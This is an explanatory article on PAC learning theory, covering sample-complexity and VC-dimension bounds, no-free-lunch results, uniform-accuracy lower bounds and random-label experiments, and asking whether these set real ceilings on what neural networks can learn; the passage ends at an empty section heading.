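# Does PAC learning theory set hard limits on what neural networks can learn from examples?

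## What a PAC guarantee says, and what would count as a ceiling

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is a mathematical framework for working out when a program that has seen some examples of a rule will predict well on new ones. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced it in 1984. For a given family of possible rules, a typical theorem gives the number of random examples and the amount of computing time a learner needs to come close to the right rule with high probability.

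Some theorems in the field show that, for certain families of rules, no learner can succeed with few examples or, under assumptions that most computer scientists accept, no learner can finish in a reasonable time. Neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, also learn from examples, so some writers read these theorems as ceilings on what such networks can ever learn. Whether those writers are right depends on which rules, data and learners each theorem covers.

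Valiant (1984) introduced PAC learning in *A Theory of the Learnable* and made finding the limits of what machines can learn a major goal. He compared his project with the theory of computability, which determines what machines can and cannot compute.

### Learning from labeled examples

In supervised learning, the learner receives inputs together with the correct answers, or labels. An input might be a photograph, and its label "dog" or "not dog". The learner uses these pairs, called training examples, to produce a rule that assigns a label to any input, including new ones. We judge the rule by its error on new examples, because a table that only stores the training examples makes no mistakes on them but is useless for any other input.

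A neural network is one way of representing such a rule. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result goes to the next layer, and the last layer gives the answer. The values of the weights determine which rule the network computes. Training usually starts from random weights. The training program runs some examples through the network and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels. It then uses calculus to find whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats the process many times. This procedure, called gradient descent, does not search through all the rules the network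 could represent.

### The definition

*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) gives the definition in its modern form. As an example, suppose a clinic describes each patient by 20 yes/no attributes (fever, cough, rash and so on) and wants a rule that recognizes a certain illness.

The instance space is the set of all possible inputs, here the 2^20 (1,048,576) possible patient descriptions. A probability distribution over this space determines how often each description turns up. The learner is not given the distribution or the target, which is the true rule that sorts patients into ill and not ill. It is given a concept class, a set of possible rules that includes the target. In the clinic this might be the set of all conjunctions, rules such as "fever and no rash" that require some attributes to be present and others to be absent.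 The learner draws independent random patients with correct labels and outputs a rule, its hypothesis, from a hypothesis class H. H may be the same as the concept class, in which case the learner is called proper, or it may be wider.

The error of a hypothesis is the probability that it disagrees with the target on a new patient from the same distribution. The user chooses two numbers between 0 and 1, where ε is the largest tolerable error and δ is the largest tolerable probability of getting a hypothesis with error above ε. An algorithm PAC-learns the concept class if, for every target in the class, every distribution and every choice of ε and δ, it outputs with probability at least 1 − δ a hypothesis whose error is at most ε. The number of examples it needs is its sample complexity, and the number of computing steps is its running time. In the *COS 511* lecture notes by Schapire and Cofer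 (2018), a class is PAC-learnable if the number of examples grows no faster than a polynomial in quantities such as 1/ε and 1/δ, and efficiently PAC-learnable if the running time does too.

Both tolerances are necessary. A learner cannot rule out rare exceptions without seeing practically every possible input, so the guarantee is only of approximate correctness. The learner may also draw an unrepresentative sample by chance, so even approximate correctness is only probable.

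Valiant's 1984 definition differs from the modern one in several details. A single parameter h set both tolerances. With probability at least 1 − 1/h, the learner had to find a rule that missed at most a fraction 1/h of the positive cases. The random examples were all positive, but the learner could also consult an "oracle", a routine that reports whether an input of the learner's choosing is positive. The output rule could miss positive cases but could never accept a negative one. Valiant remarked that one could allow errors in both directions and use two separate parameters, and the modern definition does both. Valiant's definition already limited computing time by requiring the number of steps to be polynomial in h, the number of attributes and the size of the rule.

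The guarantee is distribution-free, which means it holds for every distribution the examples might come from. Valiant explained how this is possible with an urn that holds S types of marble in unknown proportions. A learner wants to draw enough marbles to see the types that make up all but 1 percent of the urn. Valiant proved that 2 × 100 × (S + ln 100) draws suffice for 99 percent confidence, whatever the proportions are. For ten types, that is about 2,900 draws. Any types the sample misses will probably hardly ever turn up in later draws, because those come from the same urn.

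Without that last condition, when new examples come from a different distribution, a PAC guarantee no longer holds. Servedio gives the example of an animal that has learned in the savannah which plants are good to eat, and may find that knowledge worthless in a rain forest.

### How many examples are enough for a finite class

Suppose H contains finitely many rules, including the target, and the learner always finds a rule in H that agrees with every training example. It could still pick a rule that fits the sample by luck but has an error above ε. A short calculation, which Servedio credits to a 1987 paper by Anselm Blumer and colleagues, shows how many examples make this unlikely.

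Any single bad rule is wrong on a random example with probability greater than ε, so it agrees with that example with probability less than 1 − ε. The m training examples are independent, so the bad rule agrees with all of them with probability less than (1 − ε)^m. This is at most e^(−εm), because 1 + x never exceeds e^x.

There are at most |H| bad rules, where |H| stands for the number of rules in H. The probability that at least one of them agrees with the whole sample cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities (mathematicians call this the union bound), so it is less than |H| × e^(−εm). It remains to make this quantity no larger than δ. Taking logarithms and solving for m gives

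m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every bad rule gets at least one of them wrong. In that case, any rule that fits all the examples is good, however the learner chooses it.

In the clinic example, a conjunction can require each of the 20 attributes to be present, require it to be absent, or leave it out. That makes 3^20 possible rules, about 3.5 billion. For an error of at most 5 percent (ε = 0.05) with 99 percent confidence (δ = 0.01), the formula gives 20 × (21.97 + 4.61), or 532 examples. A bad rule has less than three chances in a trillion of agreeing with all 532, and across 3.5 billion rules those chances add up to less than 1 percent.

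The number of examples required stays low because it depends on the logarithm of the number of rules. Going from 20 attributes to 40 squares the number of rules, yet the requirement rises only to 971 examples. Extra confidence also requires few additional examples, since a total of 624 is enough to reduce the risk of failure from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand. Greater accuracy requires many more, because halving ε doubles the number of examples.

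Schapire showed a class at Princeton why the size of H has to appear in the formula. He asked the students to write down a 0 or a 1 for each whole number from 1 to 30, then compared their guesses with "correct" labels he had generated by flipping a coin. He treated the numbers 1 to 10 as training data and 11 to 20 as test data. The student who did best on the training data got 20 percent of those labels wrong and 40 percent of the test labels wrong. Every student's guesses had an expected test error of 50 percent, but with so many students, at least one was likely to do well on the ten training numbers by chance.

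### Finding the rule quickly

The calculation assumed that the learner can find a rule that fits. With 20 attributes, it could do this by trying all 3.5 billion conjunctions. With 100 attributes, there are about 5 × 10^47, too many for any computer to try.

The elimination algorithm, which goes back to Valiant's paper, learns conjunctions much faster. It starts with the conjunction of every possible condition, both "present" and "absent" for each attribute, which contradicts itself and so accepts nobody. It then removes every condition that a positive example violates. For example, with four attributes, the target might be "attribute 1 present and attribute 4 absent". If the first positive example has attributes 1 and 2 but lacks 3 and 4, the algorithm removes four of the eight conditions, leaving "1 and 2 present, 3 and 4 absent". If the next positive example has only attributes 1 and 3,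 the algorithm removes the remaining conditions on 2 and 3, leaving the target.

The method works because every positive example satisfies all the conditions in the target, so the algorithm never strikes out any of those conditions. Its hypothesis therefore contains all the target's conditions, perhaps with some extra ones, and rejects every patient the target rejects. This means that it fits the negative examples even though the algorithm never uses them. For the clinic, the procedure takes at most 532 × 40 checks, about 21,000, whereas an exhaustive search has billions of rules to try.

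Few classes are so convenient. The formula also applies to the class of all Boolean circuits (networks of AND, OR and NOT gates) whose size is polynomial in the number of inputs. Servedio points out that a polynomial number of examples is enough to determine a good rule in this very rich class. But finding a circuit that fits the examples may take far too long.

### When no rule in the class is perfect

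Everything so far assumes the realizable case, in which some rule in the class labels every input correctly. Real data seldom meet this condition. Two patients with the same 20 attributes may differ in whether they have the illness, or the true pattern may not be a conjunction. The agnostic case does not assume that a perfect rule exists. Instead, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must output a hypothesis whose error is at most ε above that of the best rule in H. If the best conjunction misclassifies 12 percent of patients, a hypothesis that misclassifies 17 percent meets the standard for ε = 0.05.

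This requires more examples. One mistake on the sample no longer disqualifies a rule, so the learner has to estimate error rates and compare them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, bounds the probability that a rule's error rate on the sample differs from its true error by more than ε/2. Applying the union bound to all the rules in H, as before, shows that (2/ε²)(ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) examples suffice if the learner picks the rule with the fewest training mistakes. For the clinic, that is about 21,800 examples instead of 532. The increase comes mainly from replacing 1/ε with 1/ε², and the number still grows only with the logarithm of the size of H.

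### Guarantees and lower bounds

The theorem guarantees that 532 examples are enough for every conjunction and every distribution, but it does not show that a smaller sample would fail. The true requirement may well be smaller, because the derivation added up the risks of all the bad rules as if they never overlapped and allowed for the least favorable distribution.

Schapire and Cofer's notes contain a case that makes the point vividly. Consider rules on the number line that answer "yes" to everything above some threshold and "no" to everything below. There are infinitely many thresholds, so the finite-class formula offers no guarantee for any number of examples. Yet the class is one of the easiest to learn. Mark off a stretch on each side of the true threshold that has probability ε under the distribution. If at least one training example falls in each stretch, any threshold that fits the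 sample has an error of at most ε. The probability that one of the stretches stays empty is at most 2e^(−εm), and for the clinic's values of ε and δ, 106 examples are enough. The missing guarantee reflected a crude way of counting rules. (For infinite classes a better measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way.)

The same caution applies to neural networks. A network with a million weights, each stored as a 16-bit number, can represent at most 2^16,000,000 rules. For the clinic's ε and δ, the finite-class formula gives a sufficient sample size of about 222 million examples. Someone who trains the network on 60,000 examples gets no guarantee from this theorem, but the network may still do well, and a test after training can check whether it did. The test needs far fewer examples because it judges only the one rule that training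 produced. If that rule's error were above 5 percent, it would have less than a 1 percent chance of getting 93 fresh examples all right.

Proving that something cannot be learned requires a different kind of theorem, called a lower bound. A sample lower bound is a number of examples below which no learner, whatever its method or computing power, can succeed on every target and every distribution. Suppose the clinic's concept class contained every possible way of labeling the 1,048,576 patient descriptions, and all descriptions were equally likely. If someone chose the target by flipping a coin for each description, a learner that had seen half of them would have no information about the labels of the other half, so its expected error would be at least 25 percent. Every such learner must therefore have an expected error that high on at least one target in the class.

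A lower bound of this sort applies to the class as a whole. The class of all labelings also contains every conjunction, and if the target is a conjunction, the elimination algorithm still needs only 532 examples. The bound is a ceiling for a particular network with particular data only if the rule behind the data is one of the bad cases for that network, and showing that it is requires a separate argument.

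A computational lower bound limits speed and doesn't restrict the number of examples. It means that no algorithm that runs in a reasonable time learns every target in the class under every distribution. Valiant argued informally for such a bound. Suppose there are ciphers that nobody can break in a feasible time, even after seeing how they encode messages of one's own choosing. Their encoding functions are then easy to compute, but no fast learner can learn them from examples. Computational lower bounds also concern the worst targets in a class, and they additionally depend on an unproved assumption about computing.

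### Polynomial time, P and NP

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm fast, or efficient, if it runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, n. When n is 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30.

P is the class of yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes/no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not anyone can find one quickly. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which may take an hour to fill in but only seconds to check. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow uses a larger example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity,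 2026), that of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a list of 300 names is routine, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying every group.

A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP. The group-of-friends problem is NP-hard, and so is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies a set of conditions that each involve at most three of the variables. There are tens of thousands of such problems, and either all of them have fast algorithms or none do.

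Whether P equals NP is still an open question. Most computer scientists believe they differ, and Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence at 96 percent in late November. But related conjectures have turned out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999 held that 3-SAT takes exponential time. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it in October with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than the number of variables. Such a running time can still outgrow every polynomial, so the refutation does not show that P equals NP.

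Deciding whether any rule in a class fits all the examples is a problem in NP whenever the rules are short and quick to evaluate, because anyone can quickly check a proposed rule against the examples. If P equaled NP, a learner could always find a fitting rule quickly, and the finite-class formula would then guarantee that the rule predicts well. So a proof that such a class is hard for all fast learners would also prove that P differs from NP. No one has proved that yet, so every computational lower bound of this kind depends on an unproven assumption.

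NP-hardness is also a worst-case notion. If P differs from NP, every fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem fails on some inputs, but those inputs may never come up in practice. Fortnow notes that even if P differs from NP, neural networks could keep working well on the problems people care about.

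## How many examples the worst case demands

A learner with unlimited computing time can still fail if it has too few examples. When the class of rules is infinite, counting the rules doesn't show how many examples the learner needs. Around 1970, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a better measure, based on the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way.

### Shattering and the VC dimension

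A class of rules shatters a set of points if, for every way of labeling those points "yes" or "no", some rule in the class produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension of the class, written d, is the size of the largest set it shatters. A class that shatters sets of every size has infinite VC dimension.

One class contains every rule that answers "yes" inside some interval of the number line and "no" outside it. An interval can cover both of the points 1 and 2, only the first, only the second, or neither, so the class shatters them. It can't shatter 1, 2 and 3, because any interval that covers 1 and 3 also covers 2. The same is true of any three points on the line, so intervals have VC dimension 2.

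Half-planes are rules that label points "yes" on one side of a straight line and "no" on the other. A line can separate any one corner of a triangle from the other two, or leave all three on the same side, which gives all eight labelings. Half-planes cannot shatter three points that lie in a row, but one set of three that they can shatter is enough. They cannot shatter any set of four points. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them. If the points form a quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. So half-planes have VC dimension 3. Worrell's *Computational Learning Theory* gives the general result that half-spaces in n dimensions have VC dimension n + 1.

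The VC dimension often matches the number of adjustable parameters in a rule, but not always. Worrell's counterexample is the class of rules that answer "yes" wherever sin(αx) is positive. These rules have one parameter, α, but infinite VC dimension, because for any labels at the points 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, some α makes the rule fit them.

A finite VC dimension also limits how many ways the rules can label larger sets. On 100 points, intervals can produce only 5,051 of the 2^100 (about 10^30) possible labelings. In general, a class with VC dimension d produces at most (em/d)^d labelings of m points once m is at least d, where e is about 2.718. This result, the Sauer–Shelah lemma, means the number of labelings grows no faster than a polynomial in m.

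### The fundamental theorem

Worrell gives the standard proof that the count of labelings can replace the count of rules in the argument for finite classes. Suppose we draw 2m examples, train on half of them and set the other half aside. If a rule with error above ε fits the whole training half, it will probably make at least εm/2 mistakes on the other half. Now we pair each training example with one from the other half and flip a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap them. All the examples come from the same distribution, so the swaps make no statistical difference. But the bad rule fits the training half only if all its mistakes land in the other half, which has probability at most 2^(−εm/2).

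Only the labels on these 2m points matter here, so the union bound has to cover at most (2em/d)^d labelings, however many rules there are. That number grows as a polynomial in m while the probability shrinks exponentially, so a large enough m makes the risk as small as desired. For some fixed constant c,

m ≥ c((d/ε) ln(1/ε) + (1/ε) ln(1/δ))

examples suffice for any learner that outputs a rule from the class that fits them all.

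If a class has infinite VC dimension, no number of examples suffices for every target and distribution. Leaving computing time aside, a class is PAC-learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, a result known as the fundamental theorem of PAC learning.

The theorem also has a quantitative lower bound. In 1989, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues proved in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* that every learner needs on the order of d/ε + (1/ε) ln(1/δ) examples. The lecture slides *Computational hardness in PAC learning* give an explicit version, in which any PAC learner needs at least (d − 1)/(32ε) examples if the concept class has VC dimension d above 25. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) improved the coefficient from 1/32 to 1/12.

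The upper bound has an extra factor of ln(1/ε). According to *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025), some learners that simply pick a rule that fits the examples need this factor. Steve Hanneke found a learner in 2016 that does not. Larsen's *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (2022) showed that the factor is also unnecessary for bagging, a popular practical method that trains many rules on random resamples of the data and lets them vote. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy's *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (2026) proved that three voters are enough, each trained on a third of the examples. The upper and lower bounds now match up to a constant, but the constant in the three-voter theorem is ten million. For d = 20 and δ = 0.01, the theorem's guarantee is vacuous until the sample passes about 246 million examples.

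For the clinic in the previous section, the lower and upper bounds are far apart. Take 20 patients, each missing just one of the 20 attributes, and each a different one. A conjunction can reject any chosen group of them by requiring the attributes those patients lack, so conjunctions shatter all 20 and d is at least 20. (The proof below works without the condition that d exceed 25.) With ε = 0.05, the lower bound (d − 1)/(32ε) is 12 examples, while the finite-class formula shows that 532 suffice.

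### Why no learner can do with fewer

The lower bound comes from a distribution that makes informative examples rare. Suppose the class shatters d points. The distribution gives one of them probability 1 − 8ε and divides the remaining 8ε equally among the other d − 1. Most examples then repeat the common point, which teaches the learner nothing after the first time. The common point has a fixed label, and a separate fair coin flip determines the label of each rare point. Because the class shatters the set, every outcome of the coin flips matches some rule in the class.

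If the learner gets (d − 1)/(32ε) examples, an average of 8ε × (d − 1)/(32ε) = (d − 1)/4 of them fall on rare points. So the learner sees at most a quarter of the rare points on average. The labels it has seen contain no information about the rest of the rare points, so whatever it answers there is wrong half the time. Its expected error is therefore at least 3/4 × 1/2 × 8ε = 3ε.

The error on the rare points can never exceed 8ε, so a few very bad samples among many good ones can't produce an average of 3ε. The error must exceed ε with probability at least 2/7. This probability is an average over the coin flips, so for at least one labeling the learner's failure probability is at least that high. A PAC learner with δ below 2/7 has to do better on every target, so it needs more examples. The argument works for any ε up to 1/8 and assumes nothing about how the learner works.

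For example, suppose d is 101 and ε is 1 percent. The common point has probability 92 percent, and each of the 100 rare points has probability 0.08 percent. About 25 of 312 examples fall on rare points, so the learner has to guess the labels of at least 75 rare points on average. Half of those guesses are wrong, which gives an expected error of about 3 percent.

Similar constructions show that the agnostic case, where the class need not contain a perfect rule, can require on the order of d/ε² examples. There the learner has to detect a slight bias in the labels toward one rule or another. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, examined the case where every input has one fixed correct label but the true rule lies outside the class. If any two rules in the class disagree on at most K inputs, with K finite, the number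 of examples needed grows only as about 1/ε. Their lower bound again spreads a small probability over many points, this time labeled with slightly biased coins, so that a learner with too few examples cannot tell the direction of the bias. Even in the worst case, then, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy depends on what one assumes about the labels.

### No free lunch

The same argument gives a stronger result if nothing restricts the target rule. The class of all possible rules shatters every set of points, so its VC dimension is infinite when there are infinitely many possible inputs. The earlier example of the clinic with coin-flip labels therefore extends to any number of examples m. With 2m equally likely points, the learner sees at most half of them, and its expected error is at least 25 percent. This version doesn't need the common point, which only served to make the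 number of examples required grow as the tolerated error shrinks.

By the no-free-lunch theorem, for every learner and every number of examples, there is some target and distribution on which the learner has a large error. In Worrell's version, for any class with VC dimension at least d, any learner given d/2 examples has an error above 1/8 with probability above 1/8 on some target and distribution.

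Therefore, no learner can succeed on limited data without an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the examples equally well. A bias that helps with one target hurts with another. The theorem does not limit how well a particular bias can suit the data people actually collect.

### A network with a billion weights

Applying these bounds to a neural network requires its VC dimension. In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) bounded it for ReLU networks, the common kind whose units replace negative numbers with zero. A network with W weights in L layers has a VC dimension of at most order W × L × log W, and some networks have one of order W × L × log(W/L). When a network has far fewer layers than weights, as all the usual ones do, the two expressions differ only by a constant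 factor.

The networks that reach the lower figure store many labels in the digits of each weight. If 1 means "yes" and 0 means "no", a weight with binary digits 0.101 can store the labels yes, no, yes. The input specifies a weight and a digit position. The first layer selects the weight, and later layers extract its digits in blocks until they reach the right one. With suitable weights, such a network can assign any pattern of labels to the possible combinations of weight and position, so it shatters them.

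Bartlett and colleagues give exact counts of layers and weights for this construction, so the bound can be calculated for a specific network. A network with 98 layers and a billion weights can use about 930 million of its weights to store 323 labels each, and so shatter about 300 billion points. The lower bound (d − 1)/(32ε) is then 188 billion examples for an error of 5 percent and 939 billion for 1 percent. Devroye and Lugosi's better coefficient raises the 5 percent figure to about 500 billion.

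One reason the calculation applies only partly to networks in use is that its construction needs weights with 323 binary digits. A network with a billion 16-bit weights can represent at most 2^(16 billion) rules, and shattering d points takes 2^d different rules, so its VC dimension is at most 16 billion. The lower-bound formula then gives at most 10 billion examples for 5 percent error. The requirement can still be large when precision is very low. A single unit with about a billion inputs and weights of plus or minus one shatters about a billion points, for which the formula gives about 625 million examples.

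The other, more important feature is that d refers to different classes in the two bounds. In the lower bound it belongs to the concept class, the set of possible targets, and in the upper bound it belongs to the hypothesis class, the set of rules the learner can output. The figure of 188 billion therefore applies to a learner that must succeed on every target such a network could represent, including targets that store billions of arbitrary labels digit by digit. If someone trains the same network on the clinic's data and the target is a conjunction, the lower bound for that concept class is still 12 examples, no matter how many weights the network has. A larger network weakens the theoretical guarantee, but this does not prove that learning a simple rule takes more examples.

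### The order of the quantifiers

With too few examples, every learner fails on some distribution and target, but no single target is too hard for all learners. For example, a program that always outputs the rule "fever and no rash" needs no examples when that rule is the target, but it fails on nearly every other target.

Bad targets are still common among the labelings in the proof, since a learner's failure probability is at least 2/7 on average over all of them. A learner would need luck or advance knowledge to avoid failing on them. But this average assumes that labels are assigned by coin flips, which is rarely true of the data people use to train networks. Whether the bound applies to speech or photographs depends on how closely their labels resemble random ones.

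The distribution in the proof also changes with the sample size. If the distribution in the example with 100 rare points stays fixed while the sample grows from 312 to 10,000, a learner that memorizes every label it sees and guesses the rest has an expected error of about 0.0013 percent, because it has seen nearly all the rare points. The worst-case lower bound on expected error for 10,000 examples is still 0.09 percent, because the proof uses a new distribution with rarer points for the larger sample.

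Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, argue that worst-case analysis is too pessimistic about practice, where the source of the data stays the same while people collect more. They point to experiments by David Cohn and Gerald Tesauro in the early 1990s in which errors fell much faster than PAC theory predicts. A learning curve plots a learner's error against the number of examples, n. For a class with VC dimension d, the best worst-case error after n examples is of order d/n, but this describes only the upper edge of the learning curves that different distributions produce, and each curve may fall much faster.

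### Three kinds of learning curve

Bousquet and colleagues therefore fixed the distribution first. In their framework, called universal learning, a learner must achieve a given rate on every distribution for which the class contains rules of arbitrarily small error, but the constants in the rate may differ between distributions. They proved that every class with at least three rules falls into one of three cases. The best achievable error falls exponentially, it falls as 1/n, or no rate holds for every distribution and learning may be arbitrarily slow.

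Every finite class has learning curves that fall exponentially. Once the distribution is fixed, the rules that make any errors have some smallest error rate, ε₀. The probability that any of them fits all n examples is at most |H| × (1 − ε₀)^n, which shrinks exponentially. Thresholds on the real line have learning curves that fall as 1/n, because for any learner some fixed distribution keeps the error from falling faster. For the class of all rules, learning can be arbitrarily slow. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that some learners reach zero error in the limit on every distribution. But for any learner and any rate, however slow, some distribution makes the error fall more slowly. This is a version of the no-free-lunch theorem with the distribution fixed in advance.

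Which case applies depends on how long a certain series of questions can continue. Each question asks for the label of one point, and both answers must remain possible under some rule in the class, whatever the earlier answers were. For thresholds on the real line, the questions can continue forever, because there is always a midpoint to ask about in the interval where the threshold might still lie. For thresholds at positive whole numbers, a "yes" at the point 1,000 leaves only 1,000 possible thresholds, so that branch soon ends. If no tree of such questions is endless along every branch, the curves are exponential. If one is, the rate depends on a harder version in which the first question concerns one point, the next concerns two points together, then three, and so on, with every combination of labels still possible. The curves fall as 1/n if this series must end somewhere, and learning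 can be arbitrarily slow if the series can continue forever.

By this test, some classes that are not PAC-learnable at all have exponential curves. One example from Bousquet and colleagues divides the inputs into separate blocks of 1, 2, 3 and more points. Each rule chooses one block, answers "yes" on any selection of points in it and answers "no" everywhere else. The blocks grow without limit, so the VC dimension is infinite. Yet a single "yes" identifies the block and leaves the learner only finitely many rules to consider. The class is not PAC-learnable because the worst-case distribution can shift to a bigger block as the number of examples grows, whereas this test keeps the distribution fixed.

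Fixing the distribution does not always help so much. Bousquet and colleagues cite a 1998 result by András Antos and Gábor Lugosi showing that, for every d, there is a class of VC dimension d for which every learner has some fixed distribution that keeps its error near d/(2n) at infinitely many sample sizes n. For these classes, the worst-case rate can occur even when all the data come from a single source.

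The theory also can't predict how many examples a neural network needs for a particular data set, because the constants in its rates depend on an unknown distribution. A network with a billion 16-bit weights represents finitely many rules, so its class has exponential learning curves. But the bound |H| × (1 − ε₀)^n is above 1, and therefore uninformative, until n exceeds about 11 billion divided by ε₀, and ε₀ may be extremely small. If the weights can be any real numbers, the class includes thresholds and has finite VC dimension, so the guaranteed rate is 1/n. The theory does show that learning can be fast on every fixed source even when the worst case requires many examples.

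### Small error at every point

PAC learning limits the average error, which is the probability of a mistake on a random input, but some applications need accuracy on every input. A face-recognition lock that works for nearly everyone may still open for one particular stranger, and a program that solves physics equations may need to be accurate everywhere. A learner that is accurate at every point would also remain accurate when new inputs come from a different distribution, which a PAC guarantee does not ensure.

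In *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2023) studied how many samples meeting this stronger demand requires. They considered functions that turn p numbers between 0 and 1 into one number and that ReLU networks can approximate well. Specifically, for every n, some network with n weights of limited size comes within n^(−α) of the function at every point. If α is large, small networks can approximate the function very accurately. This leaves open whether a learner could find such a network from a similarly small number of samples.

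It cannot, at least not for every such function. Grohs and Voigtlaender proved that guaranteeing an error of at most ε at every point requires at least on the order of ε^(−p) samples, however large α is. With ten inputs (p = 10) and ε = 0.1, that is on the order of ten billion samples. The bound applies to networks with at least three layers and to every algorithm that works from samples of the function, including gradient descent.

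Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, explain why and give explicit numbers. A small ReLU network can produce a bump, a function that is zero except inside one tiny box. Dividing the range of each of ten inputs into tenths gives ten billion boxes. With fewer samples than boxes, at least one box goes unsampled, and the learner cannot distinguish a function with a bump there from one that is zero everywhere, even if it chooses where to sample. For seven-layer networks with 15 inputs, layers up to 45 units wide and weights between −2 and 2, guaranteeing an error of at most 1/1024 at every point would take about 10^160 samples, far more than the number of atoms in the universe.

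The bump occupies only one ten-billionth of the space, so if its height is 1, a learner that misses it completely still has an average error of at most one ten-billionth. Low average error is a weaker requirement than accuracy everywhere, because a mistake counts only in proportion to the probability of the inputs where it occurs. A rule can therefore satisfy a PAC guarantee while being badly wrong on inputs that almost never occur.

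For root-mean-square error, an average that gives more weight to large mistakes, the number of samples no longer has to grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Grohs and Voigtlaender showed that when α is large, some algorithm, not necessarily a fast one, gets close to an error of order 1/√m after m samples. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025) proved in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* that no algorithm can guarantee a much better rate when there are many inputs. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many samples in the worst case, even if a small network could represent the function exactly.

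Trained networks do show gaps between average and maximum error. Berner and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 samples of a wavy function with a single input. Its average error was 0.0028, but at some points it was off by 0.19, nearly 70 times as much. In 8,640 other runs, they trained networks to imitate networks with randomly chosen weights and also found maximum errors well above the averages. In one case they traced the large errors to narrow spikes in the target that fell between the samples, like the bumps in the proof.

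These results also describe the worst case. They show that every algorithm does badly on at least one function, but Berner and colleagues leave open whether such failures are typical. Grohs and Voigtlaender also assume that the learner knows nothing about the function except that networks approximate it well. If a physicist also knows that a polynomial approximates it efficiently, fitting that polynomial may take far fewer samples.

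## Why trained networks do better than the worst-case count

For a network with a million weights, the finite-class formula requires about 222 million examples to guarantee an error of at most 5 percent. Networks of roughly that size classify most new photographs correctly after training on 50,000 examples, a result that the theory permits but doesn't explain.

### Networks that fit random labels

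Training may reach only a small part of what a network could represent, which would make the relevant class much smaller than it looks. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this by training standard image networks once with the true labels and once with every label replaced by a random one, which left no pattern to learn. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories such as birds and trucks, and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million in 1,000 categories. The table gives the results for four networks, including versions of Inception and AlexNet, two well-known image-recognition designs.

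| Network and data | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 14.3% | 0% | 90.2% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| Three plain layers of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | 47.6% | 0% | 89.5% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 40.2% | 4.8% | 99.9% |

The networks fit random training labels almost perfectly, with the same training settings and only a modest increase in training time. They could even fit images made of random pixels. After training on random labels, they did no better on new images than guessing, which is wrong 90 percent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 99.9 percent on ImageNet. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fit all the training labels, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks had evidently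 learned the remaining pattern while memorizing the random labels.

The usual safeguards against memorizing do not explain the difference. For the small Inception network, randomly cropping the images and penalizing large weights together reduced the test error on true labels only from 14.3 to 11.0 percent. On ImageNet, Inception V3 still fit 91 percent of the random labels with two such safeguards.

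Memorizing doesn't take an especially large network. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n inputs of d numbers each. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which they cropped to 2,352 numbers each, 102,352 weights is enough. The small Inception network has about 1.65 million.

These results show that a whole family of guarantees is too loose to be useful here. The classical proofs bound the generalization gap, the difference between error on new examples and error on the training examples, for all the rules in a class at once. This property is called uniform convergence. The bound depends on the class, the number of examples and the confidence level, but not on the labels. With random labels, the small Inception network had a gap of about 90 percentage points. A bound that covers every rule the network can represent and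 every source of labels must therefore allow a gap of about that size for 50,000 examples. It must allow the same gap when the labels are true, so it guarantees only that the error is at most about 90 percent. That guarantee is vacuous because random guessing does as well. The network's actual error with true labels was 14 percent.

A refinement called Rademacher complexity measures how closely the rules in the class can match random labels on the actual training images. It is close to its maximum for these networks, so it gives no useful bound either.

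More data does not always close the gap between a network's error on its training examples and its error on new ones. Suppose the labels are noisy, so that even the best possible rule is wrong on a fraction q of new examples. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that a network fitting every training label then has a gap of at least q, however many examples it was trained on.

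### Bounds restricted to the rules that training finds

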